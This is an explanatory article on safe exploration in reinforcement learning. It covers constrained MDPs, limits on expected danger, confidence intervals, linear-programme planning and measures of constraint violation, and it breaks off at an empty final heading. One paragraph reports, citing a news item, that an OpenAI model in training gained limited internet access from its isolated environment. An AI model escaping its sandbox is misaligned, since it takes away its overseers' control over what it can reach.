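# Safe Exploration under Expectation Constraints: Learning While Keeping Expected Danger below a Limit

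## What is the problem of learning without entering dangerous states?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting, observing what happens and collecting a numerical reward. The agent has to find out which actions are right by trying them, and some of what it tries may break a machine or injure a person. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn this way while its behaviour stays acceptably safe throughout. Researchers define "acceptably safe" in several ways. One of the most common definitions assigns a cost to every dangerous event and requires the expected cost of each behaviour the agent uses, including those it uses while learning, to stay below a fixed limit.

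### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot carrying parcels from a depot to a customer's door comes to a junction. One route cuts through a loading yard where forklifts work, and the other follows a longer footpath. The yard is faster, but forklifts sometimes hit the robot there.

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. For the robot, the states are the depot, the junction, the yard, the footpath, the door and "collision", and the actions include turning into the yard or onto the footpath. For each state and action, transition probabilities give the chance of every possible next state. Suppose a robot in the yard reaches the door with probability 0.96 and collides with probability 0.04, while the footpath always leads to the door. A reward function assigns a number to each transition. Early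 parcels are worth more, so a delivery through the yard earns 10 and a delivery by the footpath earns 6. A collision earns 0.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The description is a simplification because, as Achiam (2021) points out in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents in the real world seldom observe the whole state. For example, an agent may not see a forklift behind a stack of pallets.

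A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The choice may be random. For example, the robot could turn into the yard with probability q and take the footpath otherwise. An episode is one run of a fixed number of steps, H, from a starting state, after which the agent goes back to the start. Here an episode is one delivery. Many papers instead let the run continue forever and give later rewards less weight, which changes the formulas more than the ideas. The rewards of an episode add up to its return, and a policy's expected return, V_r(π), is the average return over all the ways an episode might go. The yard is worth 0.96 × 10 = 9.6 on average and the footpath 6, so the policy that takes the yard with probability q has an expected return of 6 + 3.6q and a collision probability of 0.04q. The robot chooses q, but at the start it does not know that the yard's collision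 probability is 0.04.

Learning costs something even when nothing dangerous happens, because an agent that is still finding out what works will often do worse than it could. Regret measures that loss. If the agent runs the policies π₁, …, π_K over K episodes, and π* is the best policy, then

Regret(K) = [V_r(π*) − V_r(π₁)] + … + [V_r(π*) − V_r(π_K)].

Regret depends on which policy counts as best. If only reward counted, π* would always take the yard, and each delivery by the footpath would add 3.6 to the regret. Under a safety requirement, π* is the best policy among those that meet it. Suppose the operator accepts an average of one collision per hundred deliveries. The best permitted policy then takes the yard a quarter of the time and earns 6.9, so a footpath delivery adds only 0.9. A robot that always drove through the yard would have a regret of −2.7 per episode, because it would earn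 more than any permitted policy can. Low regret is therefore not evidence of safety, and danger must be counted separately.

### Safe afterwards, or safe all along?

In the policy gradient method, a standard learning algorithm that Achiam uses as the textbook case, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. The algorithm then makes actions that led to high returns more likely and actions that led to low returns less likely, and the agent uses the adjusted policy to collect the next batch. Nothing in this loop steers the agent away from a bad outcome before it has happened, so the agent has to experience collisions in order to learn to avoid them.

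Suppose the robot makes 200 trial deliveries, half by each route. It will have four collisions on average, and the chance of at least one is about 98 percent. If the operator then uses the results to confine the robot to the footpath for good, the final policy will be perfectly safe, but forklifts will already have hit the robot about four times.

Safety during learning requires every policy from π₁ to π_K to be safe, whereas safety after learning requires this only of the final policy. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, use this difference to distinguish safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, instead include safety during training in their definition of the wider field. Many methods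 in that field nevertheless aim only for a safe final policy, so it is worth checking which kind of safety a given result covers.

The distinction also affects how one should measure success. Achiam argues that an evaluation ought to cover everything that happened to the agent in training, and that separate test runs of the current policy are no substitute. The measure that the thesis favours is the cost rate, the average cost over the whole of training. On that measure the robot's four collisions stay on the books however well it behaves later. (Achiam calls this a regret measure as well, though what it adds up is danger and not lost reward.)

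Yang and colleagues observe that an agent does not need to explore safely if it has an accurate simulator or a very large body of recorded data, because it can learn from that without hurting anyone. Safe exploration is needed when the agent learns in the environment where it also has to work. They think this is hard to avoid in robotics and driving, because the physics is complicated, data for a particular task are scarce and perfect simulators are rare. Training in a simulator first helps, but the agent will still meet situations in the real environment that are outside the region known to be safe.

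Training also may not always stay inside the environment set apart for it. In September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was still training gained limited internet access from an isolated environment, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This account comes from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which is based on OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

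Staying safe during learning is hard because the agent starts out ignorant in two respects. First, it may not know which states are dangerous. The robot might not know that contact with a forklift does damage until it sees the result. Second, even with a complete list of dangerous states, it may not know which actions lead to them. The robot can have "collision" on its list from the first day and still not know how often crossing the yard ends in one. An engineer can often solve the first problem by writing the list. The second is harder to solve in advance because it concerns how the world responds to the agent's actions.

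Yang and colleagues conclude that safe exploration is almost impossible in a completely unknown environment, because an agent with no prior knowledge can discover a dangerous transition only by making it. They instead start from a rough model that gives, for each state and action, a set of next states that is sure to contain the true one. The agent may take an action only if every state in that set is safe and leaves a safe way to continue. Under this rule, the robot cannot enter the yard as long as a collision there is possible, however unlikely. A limit on average danger is more lenient and can let the robot enter some of the time. Under both rules, though, the agent can gather data only where it is allowed to go, which depends on the data it already has.

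### What n observations are worth

The robot does not know the true value of 0.04, so it has to estimate it. Say it has driven through the yard 100 times and had 4 collisions. The natural estimate is 4 percent, but the same yard could easily have produced 1 collision or 8 by chance. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this chance variation. If the robot repeated the 100 drives many times and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval each time, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value.

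One such recipe is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. Let p be the true collision rate and p̂ the share of collisions in n independent trips. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05. After 100 trips the right-hand side is about 0.136, so the collision rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.176. The right-hand side falls to about 0.068 after 400 trips and 0.014 after 10,000.

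The margin shrinks like 1/√n because chance errors partly cancel. Each trip adds slightly more or fewer collisions to the total than expected. If the trips are independent, their variances add up, so the variance of the total grows in proportion to n. The typical deviation of the total is the square root of this variance, so it grows only like √n. Dividing by n to get the average gives √n/n = 1/√n. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many trips, and one more decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

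A safe learner gets the information it needs from the same trips that put it in danger. By Hoeffding's formula, estimating the collision rate to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 trips through the yard, which means about 740 collisions at the true rate. The formula overestimates the number of trips needed because it ignores the lower variance of rare events. The ordinary textbook approximation accounts for this and gives about 1,500 trips and 59 collisions. Few operators would be happy with even 59 collisions, and halving the error would still take four times as many trips.

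A learning algorithm usually needs many intervals, for instance one for each state and action, and all of them must be correct at once. To be 95 percent sure that 1,000 intervals are all correct, we can allow each one a thousandth of the permitted failure probability δ. Each interval then becomes only about 1.7 times as wide, because the width depends on the logarithm of δ. Missing data are a far bigger problem. The interval for an action the robot has never tried runs from 0 to 1, and a thousand uneventful trips along the footpath do not narrow the interval for the yard unless we assume that the two places are similar in some way. Yang and colleagues prove that some such assumption is unavoidable in their setting, because the region the agent may safely visit cannot grow unless data from inside it carry information about what lies outside.

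### How constraints became the usual formalism

The idea of maximising one quantity while keeping others within limits is older than the interest in safe exploration. Eitan Altman set out the theory of constrained Markov decision processes (MDPs with costs and limits added) in a 1999 book. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, early work on safe reinforcement learning included planning for the worst case, penalising risk and limiting the probability of failure. A 2015 survey by García and Fernández still listed explicit constraints as one of four families of safety criteria. Over the following years researchers adapted constraints to agents whose policies are large neural networks, and in 2021 Achiam's thesis proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the main formalism for safe exploration. By April 2026 constrained MDPs were the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning,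 according to Kushwaha and colleagues.

Achiam starts from engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from circumstances that lead to harm. This is a constraint on behaviour, separate from how well the system does its job. Achiam objects to subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something dangerous happens, because nobody can tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. In the delivery robot example, with a penalty of w per collision, the yard is worth 9.6 − 0.04w and the footpath 6, so the two are equal at w = 90. The best policy always takes the yard when w is below 90 and never takes it when w is above 90. No penalty singles out the policy the operator wanted, which takes the yard a quarter of the time, and even finding the value of 90 requires already knowing the collision rate. A fixed penalty also shapes the final policy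 without guaranteeing that the policies before it are safe.

Achiam also takes issue with a rival notion of safety, on which an agent is safe if it never does anything it cannot undo. This may be a decent rule of thumb for some robots, but it forbids good irreversible actions along with the bad ones. (Handing over a parcel would be hard to justify under it.)

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a designer who can get a reward wrong can get a cost wrong too. Constraints would then only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. Achiam answers that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, and that a cost may be easier to reuse, because "do not strike a human" applies to a robot whatever it is building. The second point is a conjecture in the thesis. It is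 plausible for striking humans, but less obviously so for dangers that depend on the task.

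## How is danger turned into a limit on an expected cost?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a second number attached to each state and action. Besides the reward r(s, a) there is a danger cost c(s, a), which is never negative. For the delivery robot it could be 1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. The costs of an episode add up to a total, C = c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_H, a_H), and the average of C over all the ways the episode might go is the policy's expected danger, V_c(π). The agent's problem is then to

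maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ,

where τ is the largest expected danger the operator will accept. The inequality is an expectation constraint, and a policy that satisfies it is feasible. A problem may have several costs with a limit for each, for instance one for collisions and one for battery use.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) separated danger from reward well before Achiam did, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, which first appeared in 2005. An explosion in a chemical plant may kill people, and they think it inappropriate to count such harm as lost yield. Separating the two requires little new mathematics. As Wachi, Shen and Sui explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), expected danger has the same structure as expected return, so much of the theory for one applies to the other.

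### What the limit means

Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 the first time it enters a dangerous state and no cost after that. C is then either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability that it equals 1. Expected danger is therefore the probability that the agent enters a dangerous state during an episode, and setting τ = 0.01 limits that probability to 1%.

Geibel and Wysotzki prove this for tasks that end at the first dangerous state. If the task continues, the robot may collide twice, and a cost that depends only on the present state and action cannot apply to the first collision only. The remedy is to add to the state an entry that records whether a collision has already happened. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses such an entry to turn a limit on the probability of ever breaking a rule into an equivalent limit on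 a sum of costs.

Many cost functions instead charge 1 for every step in a dangerous state. Expected danger is then the average number of such steps, and

P(at least one visit) ≤ E[number of visits],

because an episode with any visit at all contributes at least 1 to the count. Say the robot strays into a forklift lane in 1 percent of episodes and stays there for five steps each time. The expected count is 0.05, five times the probability. To bring the count down to 0.01, the robot would have to enter the lane in only 0.2 percent of episodes. A limit on the count thus guarantees the same limit on the probability, but it may rule out policies that the operator would have accepted.

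Discounting has the opposite effect because it gives later costs less weight. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the discounted risk can only be smaller than the true risk. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision after 100 steps counts for about 0.37, so a policy with a 0.027 probability of colliding at that point still meets a limit of 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that under a limit on a discounted count, the true probability of danger exceeds the permitted probability δ by at most the order of δT(1 − γ), where T is the length of the task and γ is the discount factor. A somewhat stricter limit removes this excess.

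Costs can also differ in size. If c is the repair bill in euros, a limit of 10 on its expected value allows both a guaranteed bill of 10 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bill of 10,000, whether or not an operator should treat these alike.

### Why the best policy may have to toss a coin

A version of the yard example with rounder numbers shows why the best permitted policy was a mixture of the two routes. The shortcut earns 10 on average, after accounting for lost parcels, and ends in a collision with probability 0.05. The detour earns 6 and has no risk of collision. The limit on the collision probability is 0.01.

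Always taking the shortcut exceeds the limit fivefold. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability q and the detour otherwise, its expected return is 10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 4q and its expected danger is 0.05q. The constraint 0.05q ≤ 0.01 gives q ≤ 0.2, so the best policy takes the shortcut 20 percent of the time and has an expected return of 6.8, compared with 6 for the best policy that stays within the limit without randomness.

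In an ordinary MDP, choosing randomly between policies never helps. The return of a mixture lies between the returns of the policies in it, so the agent might as well always use the better one. Under a constraint, the agent may be allowed to use the better policy only some of the time. Raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.02 would let the robot take the shortcut 40 percent of the time and earn 7.6, so near this limit each additional expected collision is worth 80 units of reward. This figure is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the counterpart of the break-even penalty of 90 in the yard example.

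*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the reinforcement learning theorist Csaba Szepesvári, uses a two-state example to show that the best action in a CMDP state may depend on how often the agent starts there, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy can be the best from every starting state. If half of the robot's deliveries began beyond the junction, where no danger remained, the robot could take the shortcut in 40 percent of the others and still keep its overall danger at 0.01.

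### Planning with occupancy measures

With two routes, we can find the right mixture by hand. On a larger map, we usually plan backwards, choosing the best action for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on. This works only if the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on what the agent would do elsewhere. A shared limit breaks this condition, because whether the robot may take a risk at the second junction depends on how much of the limit it uses at the first.

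Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out the standard way round the difficulty, which goes back to Altman. Instead of choosing action probabilities directly, the planner chooses how often each situation occurs. The occupancy measure q_h(s, a) is the probability that at step h the agent is in state s and takes action a. Averages are easy to write in these terms:

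V_r(π) = Σ q_h(s, a) r(s, a) and V_c(π) = Σ q_h(s, a) c(s, a),

where the sums run over all steps, states and actions. Both are linear in q. They are not linear in the action probabilities, because the chance of reaching the second junction in a certain way is a product of the probabilities of earlier choices.

Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The entries must be non-negative, those for the first step must match the starting distribution, and from then on probability must be conserved. The probability of being in a state at step h has to equal the probability that flows into it from step h − 1:

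Σₐ q_h(s, a) = Σ p(s | s′, a′) q_{h−1}(s′, a′),

with the right-hand sum over all previous states s′ and actions a′. These conditions are linear too. The whole problem is therefore a linear programme, the task of maximising a linear function under linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves such programmes efficiently. A problem with 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps has 25,000 unknowns. The shortcut example has two, x for the shortcut and y for the detour: maximise 10x + 6y subject to 0.05x ≤ 0.01, x + y = 1 and x, y ≥ 0. Its solution is x = 0.2 and y = 0.8.

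The planner can then compute the policy from the solution. In state s at step h, the agent takes action a with probability q_h(s, a) divided by the sum of q_h(s, b) over all actions b. This policy is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state and step. The planner can consider only memoryless policies without getting a worse result. As Szepesvári explains, for any policy that uses the whole history, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected return and expected danger.

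The geometry also shows how much randomness is needed. If a linear programme has a solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region. Without the danger limit, each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state and step. The limit cuts through the region and creates new corners on the edges between old ones. Each of these edges joins two deterministic policies that differ in a single choice, so a policy at a new corner randomises only that choice. Ross (1989) proves in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that, for long-run averages, an agent with K constraints never has to randomise in more than K states. For example, a robot with one limit may need to randomise at one junction, but no more, however large its map.

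Some operators will not want any randomized decisions. Szepesvári mentions two reasons, accountability and the difficulty of explaining such decisions. But requiring a deterministic policy makes planning much harder. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

The proof uses a map of N towns joined by one-way roads. A vehicle scores a point whenever it leaves its home town, and later points count for less. Under a deterministic policy, it always leaves a given town by the same road, so its total score can equal that of returning home every N steps only if its route visits every town once. An upper and a lower bound fix the score at that total. Deciding whether a deterministic policy can meet both constraints therefore means deciding whether the map has such a round trip,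 which is a classic NP-hard problem. Approximation is easier, and *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds near-optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time.

Geibel and Wysotzki also considered only deterministic policies, partly to keep the agent predictable. Their learning algorithm maximises the return multiplied by a weight, minus the risk. The weight starts at zero and is raised until the risk passes the limit. Like a fixed penalty, a weight cannot make the mixture the only best policy, so in the shortcut example the algorithm would choose the detour, with a return of 6.

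### Which other limits fit the same mould?

Wachi and colleagues compare seven kinds of safety constraint. The table covers most of them and adds two that they leave out, a limit on the worst tail and the ability to return. C is again the total cost of an episode, b is a budget and c_h is the cost at step h.

| Requirement | Formula | As an expectation constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Limited average danger at each step | E[c_h] ≤ τ_h for every h | Exact, with one constraint per step |
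| Limited probability of ever entering danger | P(any dangerous state) ≤ τ | Exact, if the state records an earlier entry |
| Limited probability of exceeding a budget | P(C > b) ≤ τ | Exact, if the state records the total so far |
| Limited worst tail | Average of C over the worst share α of outcomes ≤ d | Only with the total so far and a search for a cutoff |
| Never entering danger | P(any dangerous state) = 0 | Exact, with τ = 0 |
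| Always being able to return | P(return after recall) ≥ a chosen level | Only a stricter substitute, if the model is uncertain |

A limit on the probability of exceeding a budget allows small losses but restricts how often they add up to a large one. An operator might accept scratches but require that total damage exceed 1,000 euros in at most 1 percent of episodes. The best policy may then need memory, because a robot that has already caused 900 euros of damage has reason to drive differently from one that has caused none. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets the policy depend on both the current state and features of the episode so far.

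We can rewrite this limit as one on an expected cost by adding the running total to the state and assigning a cost of 1 at the end of the episode if the total exceeds b. The expected cost is then the probability that the total exceeds b. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) likewise adds a running total to the state to turn a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region into a CMDP. A cruder method leaves the state unchanged and uses Markov's inequality, by which the probability that C reaches b is at most E[C]/b. For example, limiting expected damage to 10 euros keeps the probability of 1,000 euros or more in damage at or below 1 percent, but this limit may be much stricter than necessary.

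Wachi and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that an expectation constraint can only approximate a limit on the probability of ever entering danger, by conservatively limiting the expected number of visits. However, they compare constraints on the same MDP and do not let the planner add a record of past visits to the state. With that record, an expectation constraint can express the limit exactly, by Geibel and Wysotzki's argument.

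The survey's claim that step-by-step limits on average danger include a limit on the total also needs qualification. The proof sets the threshold at each step to the expected budget that remains, which depends on the policy. Fixed thresholds cannot generally reproduce a limit on the total. For example, if the expected cost of two steps may total at most 1, a policy may incur all of it at either step. Fixed thresholds that permit both choices also permit a policy that incurs an expected cost of 1 at each step, for a total of 2. Fixed limits at H steps can, however, be written as H expectation constraints.

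A tail limit concerns how bad the bad episodes are. The usual version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages the cost over the worst share α of outcomes, for example the worst 5 percent. If 95 episodes in 100 cost nothing and the other 5 cost 20 each, expected danger is 1 but the 5 percent CVaR is 20. As Kushwaha and colleagues point out, such measures usually break the linear structure of a CMDP. The reason is that which outcomes belong to the worst 5 percent changes with the policy. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev partly restores the structure:

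CVaR = the minimum over z of z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/α.

For any fixed cutoff z, the right-hand side is an ordinary expectation of a cost incurred at the end of the episode. The planner can therefore add the running total to the state and try different values of z. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) cites 2011 work by Bäuerle and Ott that minimises a tail average by enlarging the state.

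A limit that must hold with certainty at every step suits cases where one violation is enough to cause the damage. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can be ruined if it exceeds its torque limit once. The designer can express such a limit by assigning a cost of 1 to each violation and setting τ to 0. Since costs are never negative, their average is zero only if violations have probability zero. The same method expresses "never enter a dangerous state". In the shortcut example, it leaves only the detour, so reducing the risk from 1 percent to zero lowers the return from 6.8 to 6.

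An exact translation may still require a lot of computation, because it needs a copy of every state for each possible running total. The number of totals can become very large when costs come in many different sizes. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a budget that the agent must never exceed, and proves that finding even a roughly optimal policy is NP-hard in general. If the agent may exceed the budget slightly, the planner can round the totals to a manageable number of values, and the computation then takes polynomial time for costs that are not too large.

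### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined safety differently in an early paper, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They observed that exploration algorithms usually rely on the agent being able to get from any state to any other, so that it can eventually recover from any mistake. A robot helicopter that crashes, however, cannot fly home. They therefore called a policy safe if the agent, if recalled at a random moment, could still return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability, for instance 0.9.

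The agent does not know the true MDP, so Moldovan and Abbeel give it a belief, a probability distribution over possible MDPs. The return probability is an average over this belief for a single return policy, so it is not enough for each MDP to have its own way back. If the way back is to the left in one MDP and to the right in another, and a wrong turn is fatal, an agent that cannot tell the two apart is not safe.

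The planner also cannot average the possible worlds into one model. If the way home leads through a gate that is equally likely to be always open or always locked, the true chance of returning is 0.5. In the averaged model, each push on the gate succeeds with probability 0.5 regardless of earlier pushes, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get through eventually.

Imposing the exact requirement is NP-hard. The proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", all of which must be true together. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula is a standard NP-hard problem. Moldovan and Abbeel turn the formula into a road home with one barrier per clause. Each barrier has three doors, one for each part of the clause, and a door is open only if its part is true. The robot believes all assignments are equally likely. Once it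 leaves home and waits at the far end of the road, it has some chance of returning if and only if the formula can be satisfied. An algorithm that could always recognise safe policies would therefore also solve the logical problem.

Their way out is a stricter condition that is easy to compute. They do use the averaged model, but add a negative correction to the reward wherever the belief is uncertain about the next state:

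σ(s, a) = Σ E_β[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the uncertain transition probability, p is its average, and E_β averages over the belief. For quantities that lie between 0 and 1 in every possible world, such as a return probability, the corrected value provably never exceeds the true average. At the gate, the correction is −0.25 for passing and −0.25 for staying put. Together they cancel the 0.5 that the robot gains from its chance of passing, so the estimated return probability falls from 1 to 0. The true probability is 0.5, so the estimate is cautious by a wide margin.

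The method first solves an ordinary MDP for the best way home, which gives a lower bound on the return probability from each state. It then solves a CMDP in which the agent collects rewards and bonuses for visiting unfamiliar places, while the expected return probability, corrected again for uncertainty, stays above a chosen level. This expectation constraint is stricter than the requirement it replaces. The agent plans again after every step. The CMDP's solutions usually involved randomness, and following them sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly, so it took the safest of the proposed actions instead.

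One test of the method used a simulated Mars rover that could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. The rover explored a 2 km by 1 km map for 15,000 steps, and the test measured the reduction in its uncertainty about the terrain, in units of entropy. With unrestricted exploration, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and the reduction was 3,214. The reduction was 7,680 with a required return probability of 0.98, 12,660 with 0.90 and 35,975 with 0.70. Applying the 0.98 constraint to the averaged model without the correction did as badly as having no constraint.

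In this terrain, caution helped exploration, because a rover in a crater can gather no more information. The result comes from one simulated landscape and depends on a belief about unseen ground that was fairly accurate because of satellite measurements. Each time the algorithm plans, it treats the rover's current position as the new home. The 0.98 therefore applies to each plan separately, and small risks can add up over thousands of steps.

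## What does a guarantee of safety during learning promise?

An expectation constraint limits the expected danger of a single policy, but a learner runs K policies one after another. To call the whole run safe, we need a rule for combining the K comparisons with that limit. Researchers use several such rules, and an algorithm that does well under one may do badly under another.

### Signed, positive and zero violation

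In episode k, the learner's expected danger differs from the limit by V_c(π_k) − τ, which is negative if the policy is cautious. Signed violation adds these differences up as they are:

Signed(K) = [V_c(π₁) − τ] + … + [V_c(π_K) − τ].

Positive violation replaces every negative difference by zero before adding:

Positive(K) = max(0, V_c(π₁) − τ) + … + max(0, V_c(π_K) − τ).

Zero violation is a requirement that a learner either meets or fails. Every policy must stay within the limit, with high probability:

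P( V_c(π_k) ≤ τ for every k from 1 to K ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee can fail with probability at most δ because the data may be misleading, as with a confidence interval. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) aims for zero violation with this same allowance for failure, and assumes that the learner starts with a policy it knows to be strictly within the limit.

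Suppose danger is the number of steps the delivery robot spends in a forklift lane, and the limit is an average of one step per delivery. The robot alternates between a policy with an expected danger of 1.5 and one with 0.5. Its signed violation is 0.5 after each odd-numbered episode and 0 after each even-numbered one. Its positive violation grows by 0.5 every other episode and reaches 250 after 1,000 episodes.

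Efroni and colleagues call this error cancellation. Regret can also be negative, so it can cancel in the same way. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an alternating learner may therefore have zero total regret and zero total constraint violation while being unsafe in every second episode.

How much cancellation matters depends on who bears the danger. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, object to it because avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. That is true, but a robot that stays exactly at the limit also crashes. The expected total danger over K episodes is Kτ plus the signed violation, so the alternating robot spends 1,000 steps in the lane on average over 1,000 deliveries, as many as a robot that reaches the limit every time. An operator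 who cares only about that total loses nothing by cancellation. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, accordingly regard the signed measure as standard for budgets and long-run averages.

The case for positive violation is stronger when caution in one episode cannot make up for harm in another. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. Extra caution with the next patient does not help a patient already treated under a policy that exceeded the limit.

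The terminology in this field can mislead. Signed violation is also called "weak" or "soft" violation, and positive violation is also called "strong" or "hard" violation. Some authors write only "constraint violation", which in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), for instance, means the signed sum, set to zero if the total is negative. By that measure, the alternating robot would never score above 0.5.

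The term "hard constraints" is also ambiguous. Stradi and colleagues find that it is used for three different guarantees. The first is that positive violation grows more slowly than K, which requires only that some policy meets the constraint. The second is that positive violation stays below a constant however long learning lasts. This requires strict feasibility, meaning that some policy has an expected danger strictly below the limit, but the learner need not know which policy. Their algorithm for this case may break the limit while it spends a fixed number of episodes finding such a policy, and then it learns safely. The third is zero violation, which requires the learner to know a strictly feasible policy from the start.

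### Planning with optimistic estimates

Efroni and colleagues gave the first algorithms with a good bound on positive violation for general CMDPs. In their setting, there are finitely many states and actions, and the learner runs K episodes of H steps, each from the same starting state. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, and it observes rewards and costs only for the actions it takes. Some policy meets the constraint, but the learner does not know which one, so it cannot avoid all violation at the beginning. The aim is to keep the total violation small.

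"Small" here describes how slowly the total violation grows with the number of episodes, K. Ignoring constants, a total that grows like √K is 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average violation per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If the total grows like K, the average does not fall.

Before each episode, the main algorithm computes a confidence interval for every cost and every transition probability. It then makes a new plan as if each cost were at the low end of its interval and the transition probabilities were whichever values within their intervals allow the best plan. Such optimism is a standard way to encourage exploration, but here it also applies to danger, so the algorithm treats an action as harmless until it has evidence of harm. As long as the intervals are correct, this optimism keeps the best permitted policy among the candidates, so the planning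 problem always has a solution.

The planner solves this problem as a linear programme over occupancy measures. Because it optimises over transition probabilities as well as the policy, it needs an unknown for every combination of state, action, next state and step. For 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps, that makes 2.5 million unknowns instead of 25,000. A second version needs only 25,000 because it uses the average transition estimates, and it lowers the costs further to compensate. Its bounds grow at the same rate but have a larger constant term.

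Both versions keep positive violation at order √K, apart from logarithmic factors, because the proof can treat every episode separately. The plan for an episode meets the limit according to the estimates. The true danger can exceed the limit only by as much as the estimates are wrong, and the widths of the intervals along the way bound that error. For an action tried n times, the width is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and

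1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n < 2√n.

The errors therefore add up to something of order √K, and no episode needs credit from a cautious one.

A learner can meet this guarantee and still exceed the limit early in learning. In the shortcut example, an optimistic robot takes the shortcut on every delivery until the low end of its confidence interval for the collision probability passes the limit of 0.01. With the 95 percent Hoeffding interval, that happens after about 1,150 trips and 58 collisions, five times as many as the limit allows. Narrower intervals would shorten this phase but not remove it.

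### A price on danger

Linear programmes of this size become impractical when there are many states. Efroni and colleagues therefore also analysed two algorithms that replace the limit by a price λ on each unit of danger. The agent then maximises V_r(π) − λV_c(π), which is an ordinary MDP without a constraint. Unlike a fixed penalty, the price changes after every episode:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[V̂_c(π_k) − τ]).

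Here V̂_c is the optimistic estimate of expected danger and η is a step size. The penalty weight on danger rises after a violation and falls after a cautious episode.

In optimisation theory, the policy is called the primal variable and the penalty per unit of danger is called the dual variable. The dual algorithm computes the best policy from scratch each time the penalty changes. The primal-dual algorithm only adjusts the current policy, making an action more likely if its estimated future reward, minus the penalty for its danger, is high. This takes much less computation, and most modern safe reinforcement learning with neural networks follows this scheme. Both algorithms assume strict feasibility, which keeps the penalty needed to enforce the limit finite.

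Lagrange multipliers tend to overshoot, and the shortcut example shows this even if the robot knows the danger exactly. The two routes are equally good when the multiplier is 80, as calculated earlier. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and η is 100. Each episode with the shortcut raises it by 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4, and each episode with the detour lowers it by 1. After 20 shortcuts it reaches 80, and from then on the robot takes the shortcut in one episode out of five.

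On average, this is exactly the best permitted mixture, and signed violation stays near 0.8. But the robot never runs the mixture as a policy. It runs "always take the shortcut" in one episode out of five. That policy has five times the permitted danger, so positive violation grows without bound, by 0.04 every five episodes.

Efroni and colleagues proved bounds of order √K on signed violation for both algorithms that use Lagrange multipliers, but none on positive violation. They did not think a better proof would produce one, because the optimisation theory behind these methods guarantees only that the average over all episodes approaches the optimum. They left open whether any algorithm of this type could do better.

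The oscillation also affects which policy an operator can use after training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantee covers a mixture policy, which requires storing every policy from training and drawing one at random. If the operator of the delivery robot draws a new policy before each delivery, the collision probability is close to 0.01. But if the operator draws once and keeps that policy, there is about a one-in-five chance that the robot will always take the shortcut.

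### Damping the oscillation

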